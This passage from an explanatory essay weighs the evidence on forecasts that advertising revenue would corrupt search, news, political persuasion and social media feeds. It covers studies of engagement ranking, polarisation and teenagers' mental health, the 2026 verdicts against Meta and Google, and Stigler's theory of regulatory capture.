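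Both sides have appealed. According to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026), Google argues that it won its position by "competition on the merits". The government still wants a ban on the payments. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that they jointly asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026. In a separate case about the tools that websites and advertisers use to trade ads, Judge Leonie Brinkema also declined to break up the company. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, objects that both judges found Google had broken the law and then left it with the means to keep its power. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work Even if Company Stays on Top*, is more hopeful. But the search remedies are meant to help competitors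 and do not limit how much of a results page Google may fill with ads.

### Advertisers and the news

Brin and Page based their forecast partly on the history of newspapers and broadcasters, which had depended on advertisers for much longer than search engines had. Some of the early evidence concerned cigarettes. Kenneth Warner and colleagues, in *Cigarette Advertising and Magazine Coverage of the Hazards of Smoking* (1992), studied 99 American magazines over 25 years. A magazine without cigarette ads had an 11.9% chance of publishing an article on the risks of smoking in a given year, compared with 8.3% for a magazine with them. Among women's magazines, the figures were 11.7% and 5.0%.

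A gap like this could have an innocent explanation, since tobacco companies may simply have preferred magazines whose readers didn't care to read about lung cancer. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, had more detailed data and could compare the funds that financial publications recommended with similar funds they ignored. They accounted for each fund's characteristics, including its costs and past returns, and for its managers' total advertising spending. *Money*, *Kiplinger's Personal Finance* and *SmartMoney* were still more likely to recommend funds from companies that had advertised in their own pages. The study found little sign of this in the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal*.

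This is probably because a personal finance magazine depends heavily on advertising from fund companies, whereas a national newspaper that offends a fund company can still sell ads to department stores. But editors at the two newspapers may also have had stricter rules, and five publications are too few to tell these explanations apart.

Readers seem to have lost little by following the magazines' advice. Recommendations brought money into a fund but didn't predict its returns, and the funds that Reuter and Zitzewitz calculated the magazines would have recommended without the bias performed about as well. This is partly because it is hard to pick funds. In a later study of wine ratings, Reuter found that *Wine Spectator*, which sells advertising, scored its advertisers' wines a little under one point higher on a 100-point scale, relative to the scores of a rival that took no ads.

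*Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2021) examined how American newspapers covered car safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. Carmakers want less coverage of recalls than readers do, so the amount of coverage helps show whose wishes a newspaper is following. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years, and the difference was larger for more serious defects. A manufacturer probably advertises most where many people drive its cars, and newspapers there should cover its recalls more, so differences in car ownership would tend to hide the bias rather than create it.

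Beattie and colleagues also found evidence, which they call only suggestive, that less coverage led to more road deaths. Competition between newspapers for readers reduced the bias, but competition from online platforms for advertising increased it, presumably because a newspaper that is losing advertisers tries harder to keep the rest. Someone who expected newspapers to become more independent as their advertising revenue shrank would have been wrong in this case.

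### The hidden persuaders

The journalist Vance Packard warned in *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957) that advertisers were using psychology to influence people without their knowledge. A year later, in *The Affluent Society*, the economist J. K. Galbraith argued that companies created many of the wants they satisfied, so producing more did not prove that people were better off. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that people learn nearly all their wants from others, including the desire to read novels. He added that no single producer could determine what people wanted, because so many others were trying to influence them.

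Similar fears returned after the 2016 American election, when many people learned about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's campaign. The firm had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users and boasted that it could tailor messages to each voter's personality. Critics warned that campaigns could now manipulate enough voters to threaten democracy.

Television is the best place to test Packard's and Galbraith's fears, because advertisers relied on it for decades. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (2021), Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman studied 288 brands of everyday products such as drinks and detergents. They compared sales in neighbouring American counties on opposite sides of television market boundaries, where people can live similar lives but see different numbers of ads. They found that doubling a typical brand's advertising would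 raise its sales by only about 1%. For about two thirds of the brands, they couldn't distinguish the effect from zero.

If such a brand has $100 million in sales and keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar as profit before ad costs, doubling its advertising would earn an extra $300,000 before those costs. That buys very little advertising time on national television. For more than 80% of the brands, the last dollar of advertising lost money.

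Ads have more effect when people don't know the product. In *How T.V. Advertising Works* (1995), Leonard Lodish and colleagues reviewed 389 experiments in which some households with cable television saw more ads than others. They found larger effects for new products than for established ones. This suggests that advertising informs people more, and controls them less, than Packard supposed.

### eBay's experiment

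Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis report in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015) that eBay first stopped paying Microsoft's and Yahoo's search engines for ads on searches that contained its own name, and about 99.5% of the lost clicks came through the free link instead. eBay had been paying for visitors it would have received anyway, even though search ads ought to work better than television ads because they reach people who are already looking for something. The airline in Brin and Page's example, by contrast, had to buy an ad because the search engine left out its home page.

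eBay then switched off its Google ads for other searches, such as those for particular products, in about 30% of American media markets. Over two months, sales there hardly changed compared with the rest of the country. The researchers estimated a return of −63%, which means that eBay lost 63 cents of every dollar it spent, though the margin of error ran from a loss of 3 cents to one of more than a dollar. The ads did attract people who were new to eBay or seldom used it, but most of the money went on clicks by regular customers.

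These results come from one famous company, and a small, little-known shop could gain far more from the same ads. They still matter here because eBay, despite having skilled analysts and plenty of data, had been losing money on ads without knowing it.

### Political ads

Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users for the six weeks before the 2020 American election, with the cooperation of the platforms' owner, Meta. The experiments included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. In 2025 they reported in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* that removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, donations, knowledge, polarisation or opinions of the candidates.

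The experiment removed ads from both parties, and the effects of those ads might have been cancelling each other out. However, most presidential ads went to a party's own supporters, often to ask for money, so few people saw an even mixture. A more serious limitation is that people who saw no ads could still hear the same messages from friends and on television.

Minali Aggarwal and colleagues avoided the problem of opposing ads by studying one side's campaign. *A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment Shows How Digital Advertising Affects Voter Turnout* (2023) describes an $8.9 million social media campaign against Trump in five closely fought states. The campaign had almost no effect on average turnout. It seems to have raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people inclined to support Joe Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among people inclined to support Trump.

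Television ads may matter somewhat more. In *Political Advertising and Election Results* (2018), Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti compared neighbouring counties in different television markets and found that a one-standard-deviation advantage in advertising widened a party's winning margin by about half a percentage point. Half a point can decide a close election, so campaigns have good reason to buy ads even though they change very few voters' minds.

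### How weak persuasion supports a large industry

The same is true of ordinary products. Suppose an ad costs half a cent per viewer, and one viewer in a thousand then buys something that earns the advertiser $10. The average revenue is one cent per viewer, twice the cost, even though the other 999 bought nothing. Packard was right that companies would study people's psychology and spend heavily on persuading them. But a company can profit from advertising without having much power over anyone, so the size of the industry is poor evidence of its influence.

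Advertisers can also keep spending on unprofitable ads, because it is very hard to measure an ad's return. The simplest method compares sales to people who saw an ad with sales to people who didn't, but advertisers target people who are likely to buy, so the comparison can credit the ad with sales that would have happened anyway. When Blake and colleagues simply compared ad spending with sales in eBay's data, they estimated a return of more than 4,100%, but their estimate from the experiment was −63%.

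Even a proper experiment may not settle the question. Randall Lewis and Justin Rao, in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), examined 25 large ones and found that the margin of error on the return was typically more than 100 percentage points wide. The difficulty is that customers' spending varies enormously. Suppose customers spend $7 on average with a standard deviation of $70, half of each sale is profit, and an ad costs 14 cents per person. The ad breaks even if it adds 28 cents to average spending. With a million people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is

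1.96 × 70 × √(2 / 1,000,000) ≈ $0.19

If the measured increase is 28 cents, the true increase could be anywhere from about 9 to 47 cents. After an experiment on two million people, the company would know only that its return was between losing about 70% and gaining about 70%.

Few people in advertising have a reason to test whether ads work. Agencies and platforms earn more when clients spend more, and a marketing manager who proves that the ads don't work may lose most of the department's budget. Like the financial advisers, most of them probably believe in what they sell.

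Critics have often taken sellers' claims about their power to persuade at face value. In 1957 a market researcher, James Vicary, announced that he had sharply raised cinema sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola by flashing messages too briefly for the audience to notice. The story caused alarm for years, but Vicary admitted in 1962 that he had too little data for the result to be meaningful. Britain's data protection regulator reported in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica had mostly used commonly available techniques, and that some of its own staff had doubted their accuracy. Companies that sell persuasion have an incentive to exaggerate how well it works, so people who reason from incentives should have been especially suspicious of these claims.

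None of these studies measures the effect of living with advertising from childhood. Shapiro and colleagues compared neighbours who had all seen thousands of ads, and removing political ads for six weeks can't undo years of earlier ones. Galbraith could be right that advertising as a whole makes people want more goods than they otherwise would, even if no company's ads do much to sell its own brand.

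### Verdicts

| Prediction | Payoff | Response | Effect | Counterforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines funded by ads favour advertisers over users | Held | Partly held | Partly held | Partly held |
| Advertisers bend the news | Untested | Partly held | Partly held | Partly held |
| Advertisers learn to control what people buy | Partly held | Held | Failed | Untested |
| Targeted political ads control how people vote | Untested | Partly held | Failed | Untested |

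The response premise partly held for search, because Google gave ads more of the page but didn't sell places in its unpaid results. None of these studies measured whether more favorable news coverage kept advertisers from leaving, so the payoff premise is untested for news.

The effect premise failed for both forecasts of control because the measured effects were far smaller than the critics had feared, though Galbraith's broader claim about wants remains untested. The counterforce premise is also untested, because such small effects left little for a law or a competitor to stop. Campaigns did buy many targeted ads, but aimed most of them at people who already agreed with them.

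## Social media: engagement, political division and teenagers' mental health

Selling ads gives social media companies a reason to keep people on their apps for as long as possible, because more time means more ads. Most large platforms use engagement-based ranking: they order posts by how likely a user is to click, reply, share or keep watching. Critics predicted that selling ads would lead companies to rank posts this way, and that this would spread outrage, divide societies and harm young people.

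In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser predicted that companies competing for clicks would tailor what each person saw, until people with different politics no longer knew the same facts. In March 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times* that YouTube kept people watching by recommending ever more extreme videos, and blamed Google's business of selling their attention to advertisers. Pariser expected people to see mostly what they agreed with, while many later critics expected them to see whatever made them angry, including posts from the other side. Both forecasts start from the same incentive, so knowing the incentive was not enough to tell which was right.

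In *Republic.com* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had warned that people with enough choice would sort themselves into like-minded groups. This rival forecast didn't depend on companies' incentives.

Forecasts about teenagers that came before the harm are harder to find. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said in November 2017 that the company had tried to take up as much of people's time and attention as possible, and that "God only knows what it's doing to our children's brains". The psychologist Jean Twenge linked smartphones to teenagers' unhappiness in her book *iGen*, published the same year. But depression among American teenagers had been rising since about 2012, so Twenge was explaining a change that had already begun.

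### What companies chose to rank

Facebook made the best-documented choice in January 2018, when it began to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) describes this as a shift from passive signs of interest, such as clicks, to active ones, such as shares and reactions. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, so the company appeared to be giving up revenue for its users' sake.

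Internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 make this less convincing. They show that Facebook had worried about a fall in comments and other activity, and that staff later warned the new ranking rewarded angry posts. In 2020 Zuckerberg was reluctant to apply one remedy widely if it would noticeably reduce the interactions the company was trying to increase. This is unusually direct evidence for the response premise, because it shows the person in charge weighing a known harm against engagement.

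Other companies made similar choices. Twitter introduced an algorithmic feed in 2016, and by April 2023 it ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would linger on a post for at least two minutes.

### Angrier feeds

Twitter, which became X in July 2023, also let users choose a chronological feed of the latest posts from accounts they followed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied both feeds in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they collected the first ten posts that each of 806 American users would have seen in each feed, then showed users the posts in random order and asked about each one.

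Posts from the engagement-based feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies. Among political posts, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after reading posts from that feed.

Users liked the feed's posts slightly better overall than those in the chronological feed, but they liked its political posts less. This only partly supports the idea that the feed was giving people what they wanted. Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the posts that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry, mainly because it left out attacks on the user's own side. It contained about as many attacks on the other side as before, so companies aren't responsible for all of the hostility that people see.

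Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment that William Brady and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. They ran it on Bluesky, a smaller competitor of X that lets outsiders write their own ranking systems, so they knew exactly what each one did. For eight weeks around the 2024 American election, 2,000 users saw a chronological feed, an engagement-based feed, or one designed to limit the influence of extreme users. Compared with the chronological feed, engagement-based ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it.

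People with the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how much other users disapproved of toxic posts. But they didn't post, like or share differently, at least over two months. Bluesky's users lean left, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere, but Milli and colleagues found effects in the same direction on Twitter.

A third study helps explain why a feed would show people things they dislike. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their values and compared these with the posts in their feeds. X's algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that fitted them. Users mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but often replied to things they didn't.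 Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), yet the algorithm seemed to learn a lot from them.

The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. However, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, largely confirmed the explanation. He said on X in August 2026 that the system for predicting replies had been the largest cause of posts designed to provoke anger. The company had changed the system the month before to favour friends' posts, which he said had cut those provocative posts by about a factor of ten.

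### Whether outrage pays

Ranking by engagement seems to be profitable. Twitter's tests showed that its algorithm kept people on the site longer than a chronological feed did, and Facebook and Instagram users spent much less time on those platforms when researchers gave them a chronological feed in 2020. It is less clear that a company needs outrage to get this benefit.

For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues held a competition for better ranking systems, then tested three of the entries and two systems of their own on 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X. A browser extension changed the users' feeds for up to six months around the 2024 election. One system promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and moral outrage, and another added news from reliable sources. On average, the new systems lowered daily use of Facebook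 by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but raised daily use of X by 0.32 minutes.

On X, then, a less divisive feed might have earned more money. These changes amount to about 20 seconds a day, but if a platform with $100 billion in advertising revenue lost 1% of its users' time, and revenue fell in proportion, it would lose $1 billion a year. People with the new feeds also reported slightly worse experiences, so a platform might lose some of them eventually.

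Other evidence is mixed. In another experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that hiding toxic posts made people use social media less. In 2017, Facebook began giving an angry reaction the weight of five likes when ranking posts. When it stopped counting angry reactions in September 2020, its data scientists found that people saw less misinformation but were just as active, according to documents reported by the *Washington Post*. Facebook had apparently promoted anger for years without making people more active.

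### Switching the ranking off and on

If engagement-based ranking divides people, removing it should bring them closer together. Meta let academics test this during the 2020 American election by giving some consenting users a chronological feed. George Washington University's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) summarises the finding that, over three months, the chronological feed had no significant effect on political knowledge, views on issues or affective polarisation, which means feeling more warmly towards one's own party than towards the other.

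The chronological feed reduced uncivil posts on Facebook, but it also showed people more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that Facebook changed its ordinary feed after the election, as an emergency measure to limit false claims of voter fraud. The experiment therefore partly compared the chronological feed with a version of the ordinary feed that contained less misinformation than usual.

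Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the ranking on as well as off. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed, and about half of those had to switch to the algorithmic one.

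People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved to the right by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of policy priorities and views on current events. That would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who kept the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and neither switch changed affective polarisation.

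The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. X's algorithm showed people more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations, which made up 11% of the algorithmic feed and 27% of the chronological one. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. Someone who later switched it off would still see those activists' posts, because the chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows.

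Following a few new accounts can greatly change a chronological feed. Suppose someone follows 50 people who post twice a day, and the algorithm then leads them to follow five activists who post 20 times a day. Half the posts in their chronological feed will now come from the activists. In the experiment, the algorithm changed what people would see without it. The chronological feeds of people who had switched it on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not.

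This is a good reason not to treat the 2020 results as proof that ranking has no political effect, since Facebook's users had already spent years with its algorithm. But the finding about switching the algorithm on comes from only about 1,200 people, who had chosen a chronological feed and might respond differently from other users. The researchers found similar results after accounting for age, education and other measured differences, though they can't rule out an effect from differences in personality.

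The result also doesn't match the original forecast very well. Critics of engagement expected division, but X's algorithm shifted opinion in one direction, towards conservatives, whom an incentive to keep people scrolling doesn't obviously favour. An earlier study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing posts in 2016, six years before Elon Musk bought the company. The shift seemed concentrated among Republicans and independents, so it might still have widened the gap between the parties on policy, even if they disliked each other no more than before.

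### Changing the posts themselves

Experiments that target hostile posts do change how people feel about the other party. In 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or contempt for democracy, and moved them up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*). After a week, people who saw fewer such posts rated the other party's supporters 2.1 points warmer on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more rated them 2.5 points colder.

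Stray and colleagues found a smaller effect over a longer period. Their new feeds narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 points out of 100. The gap in the United States has been growing by about 0.6 points a year, so the feeds reversed about two and a half years of growth. But they lowered an index of affective polarisation by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which is very small, and the study found no effect on support for political violence.

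Both teams could change feeds only on computers, but most people use social media on their phones, so a company that changed its whole service might have a larger effect.

### Why short experiments can't measure a whole society

An experiment that changes one person's feed leaves almost everything else the same. That person's friends still use the old ranking, and so do the politicians and journalists who have learned what sort of post it ranks highly. Milli and colleagues point out that even a chronological feed contains posts that people wrote to do well under the algorithm.

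Suppose engagement-based ranking raised hostility by 10 points over a decade, eight from changes in how politicians and the press behaved and two from the order of posts in people's own feeds. An experiment that reordered individual users' feeds could detect at most two points, because the other eight would affect the treatment and control groups equally. A null result would therefore be little evidence against the larger effect, but it wouldn't show that the effect exists.

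Germano and colleagues used surveys from Italy and the United States to look for a society-wide effect of Facebook's 2018 change. After the change, people who got political information online, especially from Facebook, became more likely to hold extreme views than people who didn't. This supports the forecast, but other events could have affected the two groups differently. For example, Italy held a general election in March 2018, weeks after Facebook announced the change, and Facebook users may have followed the campaign differently from other people.

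Longer trends give less support to the idea that social media is the main cause of polarisation. Affective polarisation in the United States had been rising for decades before Facebook existed. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared twelve rich countries over about forty years and found that polarisation rose in six and fell in six, although social media spread in all of them. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024), Budak, Nyhan and colleagues argue that commentators wrongly treat social media as a primary cause of polarisation.

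Engagement-based ranking might still worsen an existing division, particularly in a country with two hostile parties and a partisan press. But the trends count against the stronger forecast that it would divide societies wherever companies used it.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Randomly giving only some teenagers access to social media would be difficult, but Facebook's early growth came close to doing this with college students. It opened to one college after another between February 2004 and September 2006, when it became available to the general public. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used this natural experiment in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), combining Facebook's arrival dates at 775 colleges with a long-running survey of students' health. Makarin later took a similar approach in the study of Tinder on American campuses.

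After Facebook arrived at a college, students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations relative to that of students at colleges that didn't yet have it. The researchers equate this with a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. Under what they call relatively strong assumptions, Facebook's arrival would explain about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades.

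The harm was greater for students who were likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those who lived off campus and missed some of the social life on it. Students also came to believe that their classmates drank more. The researchers found no significant evidence that Facebook harmed students by leading them to spend a disruptive amount of time online.

This study of early Facebook is some of the best evidence that social media can harm young people, but it provides very little evidence about engagement-based ranking. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) objects that the service had profiles and lists of friends at the time, but no feed of content until News Feed launched in September 2006. Students became unhappier before there was a feed to rank, so at least some of the harm can occur without the engagement-based ranking that critics predicted. Ranking may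 since have made students' comparisons with one another more harmful, for example by promoting the most enviable photographs, but a study of the period before News Feed can't show that.

### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on leaving social media, which was part of the 2020 research with Meta. The researchers paid some people to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election and others to do so for only the first of those weeks. The experiment included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults.

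People who left Facebook for six weeks reported an improvement of 0.060 standard deviations in an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with 0.041 for Instagram. Reason (2025) objected to commentators who publicised the Instagram result, because it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they had tested. The Facebook result remained significant after that correction.

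Both effects are small. By comparison, the average psychological treatment improves people's emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations, according to a review that Allcott and colleagues cite. A similar index for young people worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022, about nine times the Instagram effect.

The averages may hide larger effects on some users. Women aged 18 to 24 seemed to benefit most from leaving Instagram, which fits the concern about teenage girls. But the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and comparing many subgroups will turn up a few large effects by chance. For Facebook, the benefit appeared mainly among people over 35.

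Participants also spent most of the freed time using other apps. Those who left Instagram spent all of it that way, so the experiment compares using Instagram with using other apps, rather than with playing sport or seeing friends. If those other apps are harmful too, a teenager who gave them up along with Instagram might benefit more.

### The dispute over teenagers

Psychologists have disagreed for years about how much social media has contributed to the decline in teenagers' mental health. Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media were a major cause. In a review of the book for *Nature*, Candice Odgers replied that most studies had found small, mixed or no effects, and that unhappiness may lead teenagers to use social media more.

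Researchers have recently tried to separate these possibilities by following the same children over time, but their results conflict. In 2025 Jason Nagata and colleagues reported on nearly 12,000 American children, whom they followed from the age of nine or ten. When children used social media more than they usually did, their symptoms of depression tended to be worse a year later, while worse symptoms did not predict more use. But researchers at the University of Manchester, who followed 25,000 English pupils aged 11 to 14 for three years, found no evidence that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression the following year.

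Neither study assigned children to use social media, so some other change in a child's life could have affected the results. Both also relied on children's own estimates of how long they spent on it. These estimates are often inaccurate, and such errors tend to hide real effects.

People who suspect a large effect have a good argument that experiments removing one person at a time could miss much of the benefit of removing everyone. A teenager who leaves Instagram while everyone else stays may miss invitations and jokes, which would offset some of the benefit. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that college students wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for a month if others kept using it, but would on average have paid $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to leave. The college study avoids this problem because Facebook reached whole campuses. It found a larger effect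 than the deactivation experiment, though the service and the users were different.

A small average effect can also produce many extra cases of illness. Suppose 10% of teenagers have symptoms above the threshold for depression, symptoms follow a bell-shaped distribution, and social media worsens everyone's symptoms by 0.06 standard deviations. The share above the threshold would rise to about 11.1%, which is about 11,000 more cases per million teenagers. That increase would matter a great deal to public health, but it would explain only a small part of a large rise in depression.

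The sceptics' best argument is that nobody has yet shown a large effect in a good experiment on teenagers. In January 2026 researchers from Cambridge and Bradford announced a trial in ten secondary schools that would limit social media for pupils aged 12 to 15. It assigns whole year groups together, so friends would cut back at the same time. Until there are results from trials like this, the most defensible estimate is a modest average harm, probably larger for some girls and for teenagers who are already vulnerable.

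### What the companies knew

Facebook's internal research made the public much more suspicious than academic studies had. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published a 2019 slide in which the company's researchers wrote, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that most of those girls said Instagram had helped or made no difference.

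Girls' own reports of how Instagram affects them are also weak evidence, because a girl who feels worse after looking at photographs of models can't know how she would have felt that year without the app.

Court filings made public in November 2025 described a stronger study. According to Reuters, Meta's researchers found in 2020 that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and the company then ended the project. Lawyers for American school districts accused Meta of burying the results, and Meta said the study's method was flawed.

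These documents are good evidence that Meta knew it might be harming people and still wanted their attention. They are much weaker evidence of the size of the harm, because the company's researchers had the same difficulties measuring it as everyone else.

### The Los Angeles and New Mexico trials

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube at a young age. The jury decided that the companies had designed the platforms negligently and failed to warn users of the dangers (Claims Journal, 2026). KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026) reported that the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and found that both companies had acted with malice, then heard evidence on punishment. The final total was $6 million, of which Meta owed $4.2 million and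 Google $1.8 million.

On 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial and rejected the companies' argument that Section 230 protected them, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Section 230, an American law, largely shields websites from liability for what their users post, but the plaintiff had sued over the platforms' design. Meta said it expected to win on appeal, and Google said it would appeal too, according to The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026).

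The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million. That case was mainly about Meta's failure to protect young users from child predators, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The New Mexico verdict is evidence that Meta neglected children's safety, but it provides little evidence about whether ranking posts by engagement makes teenagers depressed.

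The Los Angeles jury found that the companies' negligence was a substantial cause of one woman's harm. A civil jury decides whether a claim is more likely true than not, and in California nine of the twelve jurors can reach a verdict. The jury saw internal documents and heard expert witnesses, and lawyers for both sides could challenge this evidence, so its finding is more informative than an accusation. But it did not estimate how many other teenagers the platforms had harmed, or decide whether the ranking did more damage than features such as endless scrolling and notifications.

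The verdict is also compatible with a tiny average effect. Suppose Instagram worsened the mental health of one teenager in 100 by one standard deviation and didn't affect the others. The average effect would be 0.01 standard deviations, which even a large experiment might miss, yet a jury could rightly find in favour of that one teenager. Meta said after the verdict that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". That may be a fair comment on the national trend, but the claim before the jury was about one person.

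The later ruling means that a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict, which is a lower standard than proving it correct. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from the plaintiff's side, quotes Kuhl's finding that "the evidence at trial was sufficient". Jurors may have had aims besides judging the science, since one told reporters that they wanted the companies "to feel it".

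The trials may matter more for the payoff premise, because holding children's attention could become much less profitable if most plaintiffs win. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026) noted that the $6 million award would barely register on the companies' balance sheets, but that the case was the first of thousands. A thousand similar awards would cost $6 billion. Researchers at Harvard estimated that six large platforms earned about $11 billion from advertising to American children in 2022.

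### Verdicts

| Prediction | Payoff | Response | Effect | Counterforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking for engagement spreads outrage and divides societies | Partly held | Held | Partly held | Partly held |
| Ranking for engagement harms teenagers' mental health | Held | Held | Untested | Partly held |

For politics, the payoff premise partly held. Ranking by engagement keeps people online, but companies may not need outrage to keep them there. The effect premise also partly held. Feeds showed more anger, as predicted, but the measured effects on political division were small or absent. Nobody has measured the effect on a whole society well enough to say how large it is.

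No good study has compared teenagers whose apps rank posts by engagement with teenagers whose apps don't, so the claim that this ranking harms their mental health is untested. Among adults, neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues found that changing the ranking affected well-being. There is better evidence that social media itself makes some young people unhappier, but an app that didn't rank posts could have the same effect.

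The counterforce premise partly held in both cases. Facebook and X reduced the weight they gave to angry responses, juries have begun to award damages, and Australia has barred children under 16 from the main platforms. But all of this came after years of engagement-based ranking.

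## When laws and regulators change the outcome

A jury award or a new law doesn't always end a profitable practice. The economist George Stigler's well-known theory predicts that regulation will usually protect an industry's profits. He argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. People now call this regulatory capture, meaning a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to regulate. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article.

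### Stigler's forecast

Stigler developed the idea from earlier work with Claire Friedland, in which they found no evidence that regulating electricity companies had lowered prices for consumers, according to ProMarket (2022). He concluded that politicians respond to incentives much as companies do. A government can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler argued that companies usually prefer keeping competitors out to receiving money, because newcomers would soon arrive to share a subsidy. In return for these favours, companies offer campaign money, jobs and help in winning votes.

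In Stigler's account, the public lets regulation favor an industry because each person loses too little to find out about it. He estimated that limits on oil imports cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. That was about $25 a person, hardly enough to justify studying oil policy, while the refiners had billions at stake.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways, so railways had the most reason to want low limits in states where the average rail journey was short. Those states did have lower limits. For every additional 100 miles in the average rail journey, the limit for four-wheel trucks was about 2,900 pounds higher, after accounting for road quality and the number of trucks on farms. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway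 station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

Stigler's evidence on occupational licences was weaker. He expected states to license an occupation earlier where it had more members and where more of them lived in large cities. Across eleven occupations, more than half of the estimated effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and Stigler wrote that the results were "not robust".

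Later events supported Stigler's view that industries want regulation to protect them from competition, but gave less support to his view that they get it. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had allowed no new major airlines since its creation in 1938. But Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, and in 1980 it opened trucking to more competition over the objections of the trucking companies and their main union. If the industries had controlled their regulators as firmly as Stigler thought, they should have been able to block these changes.

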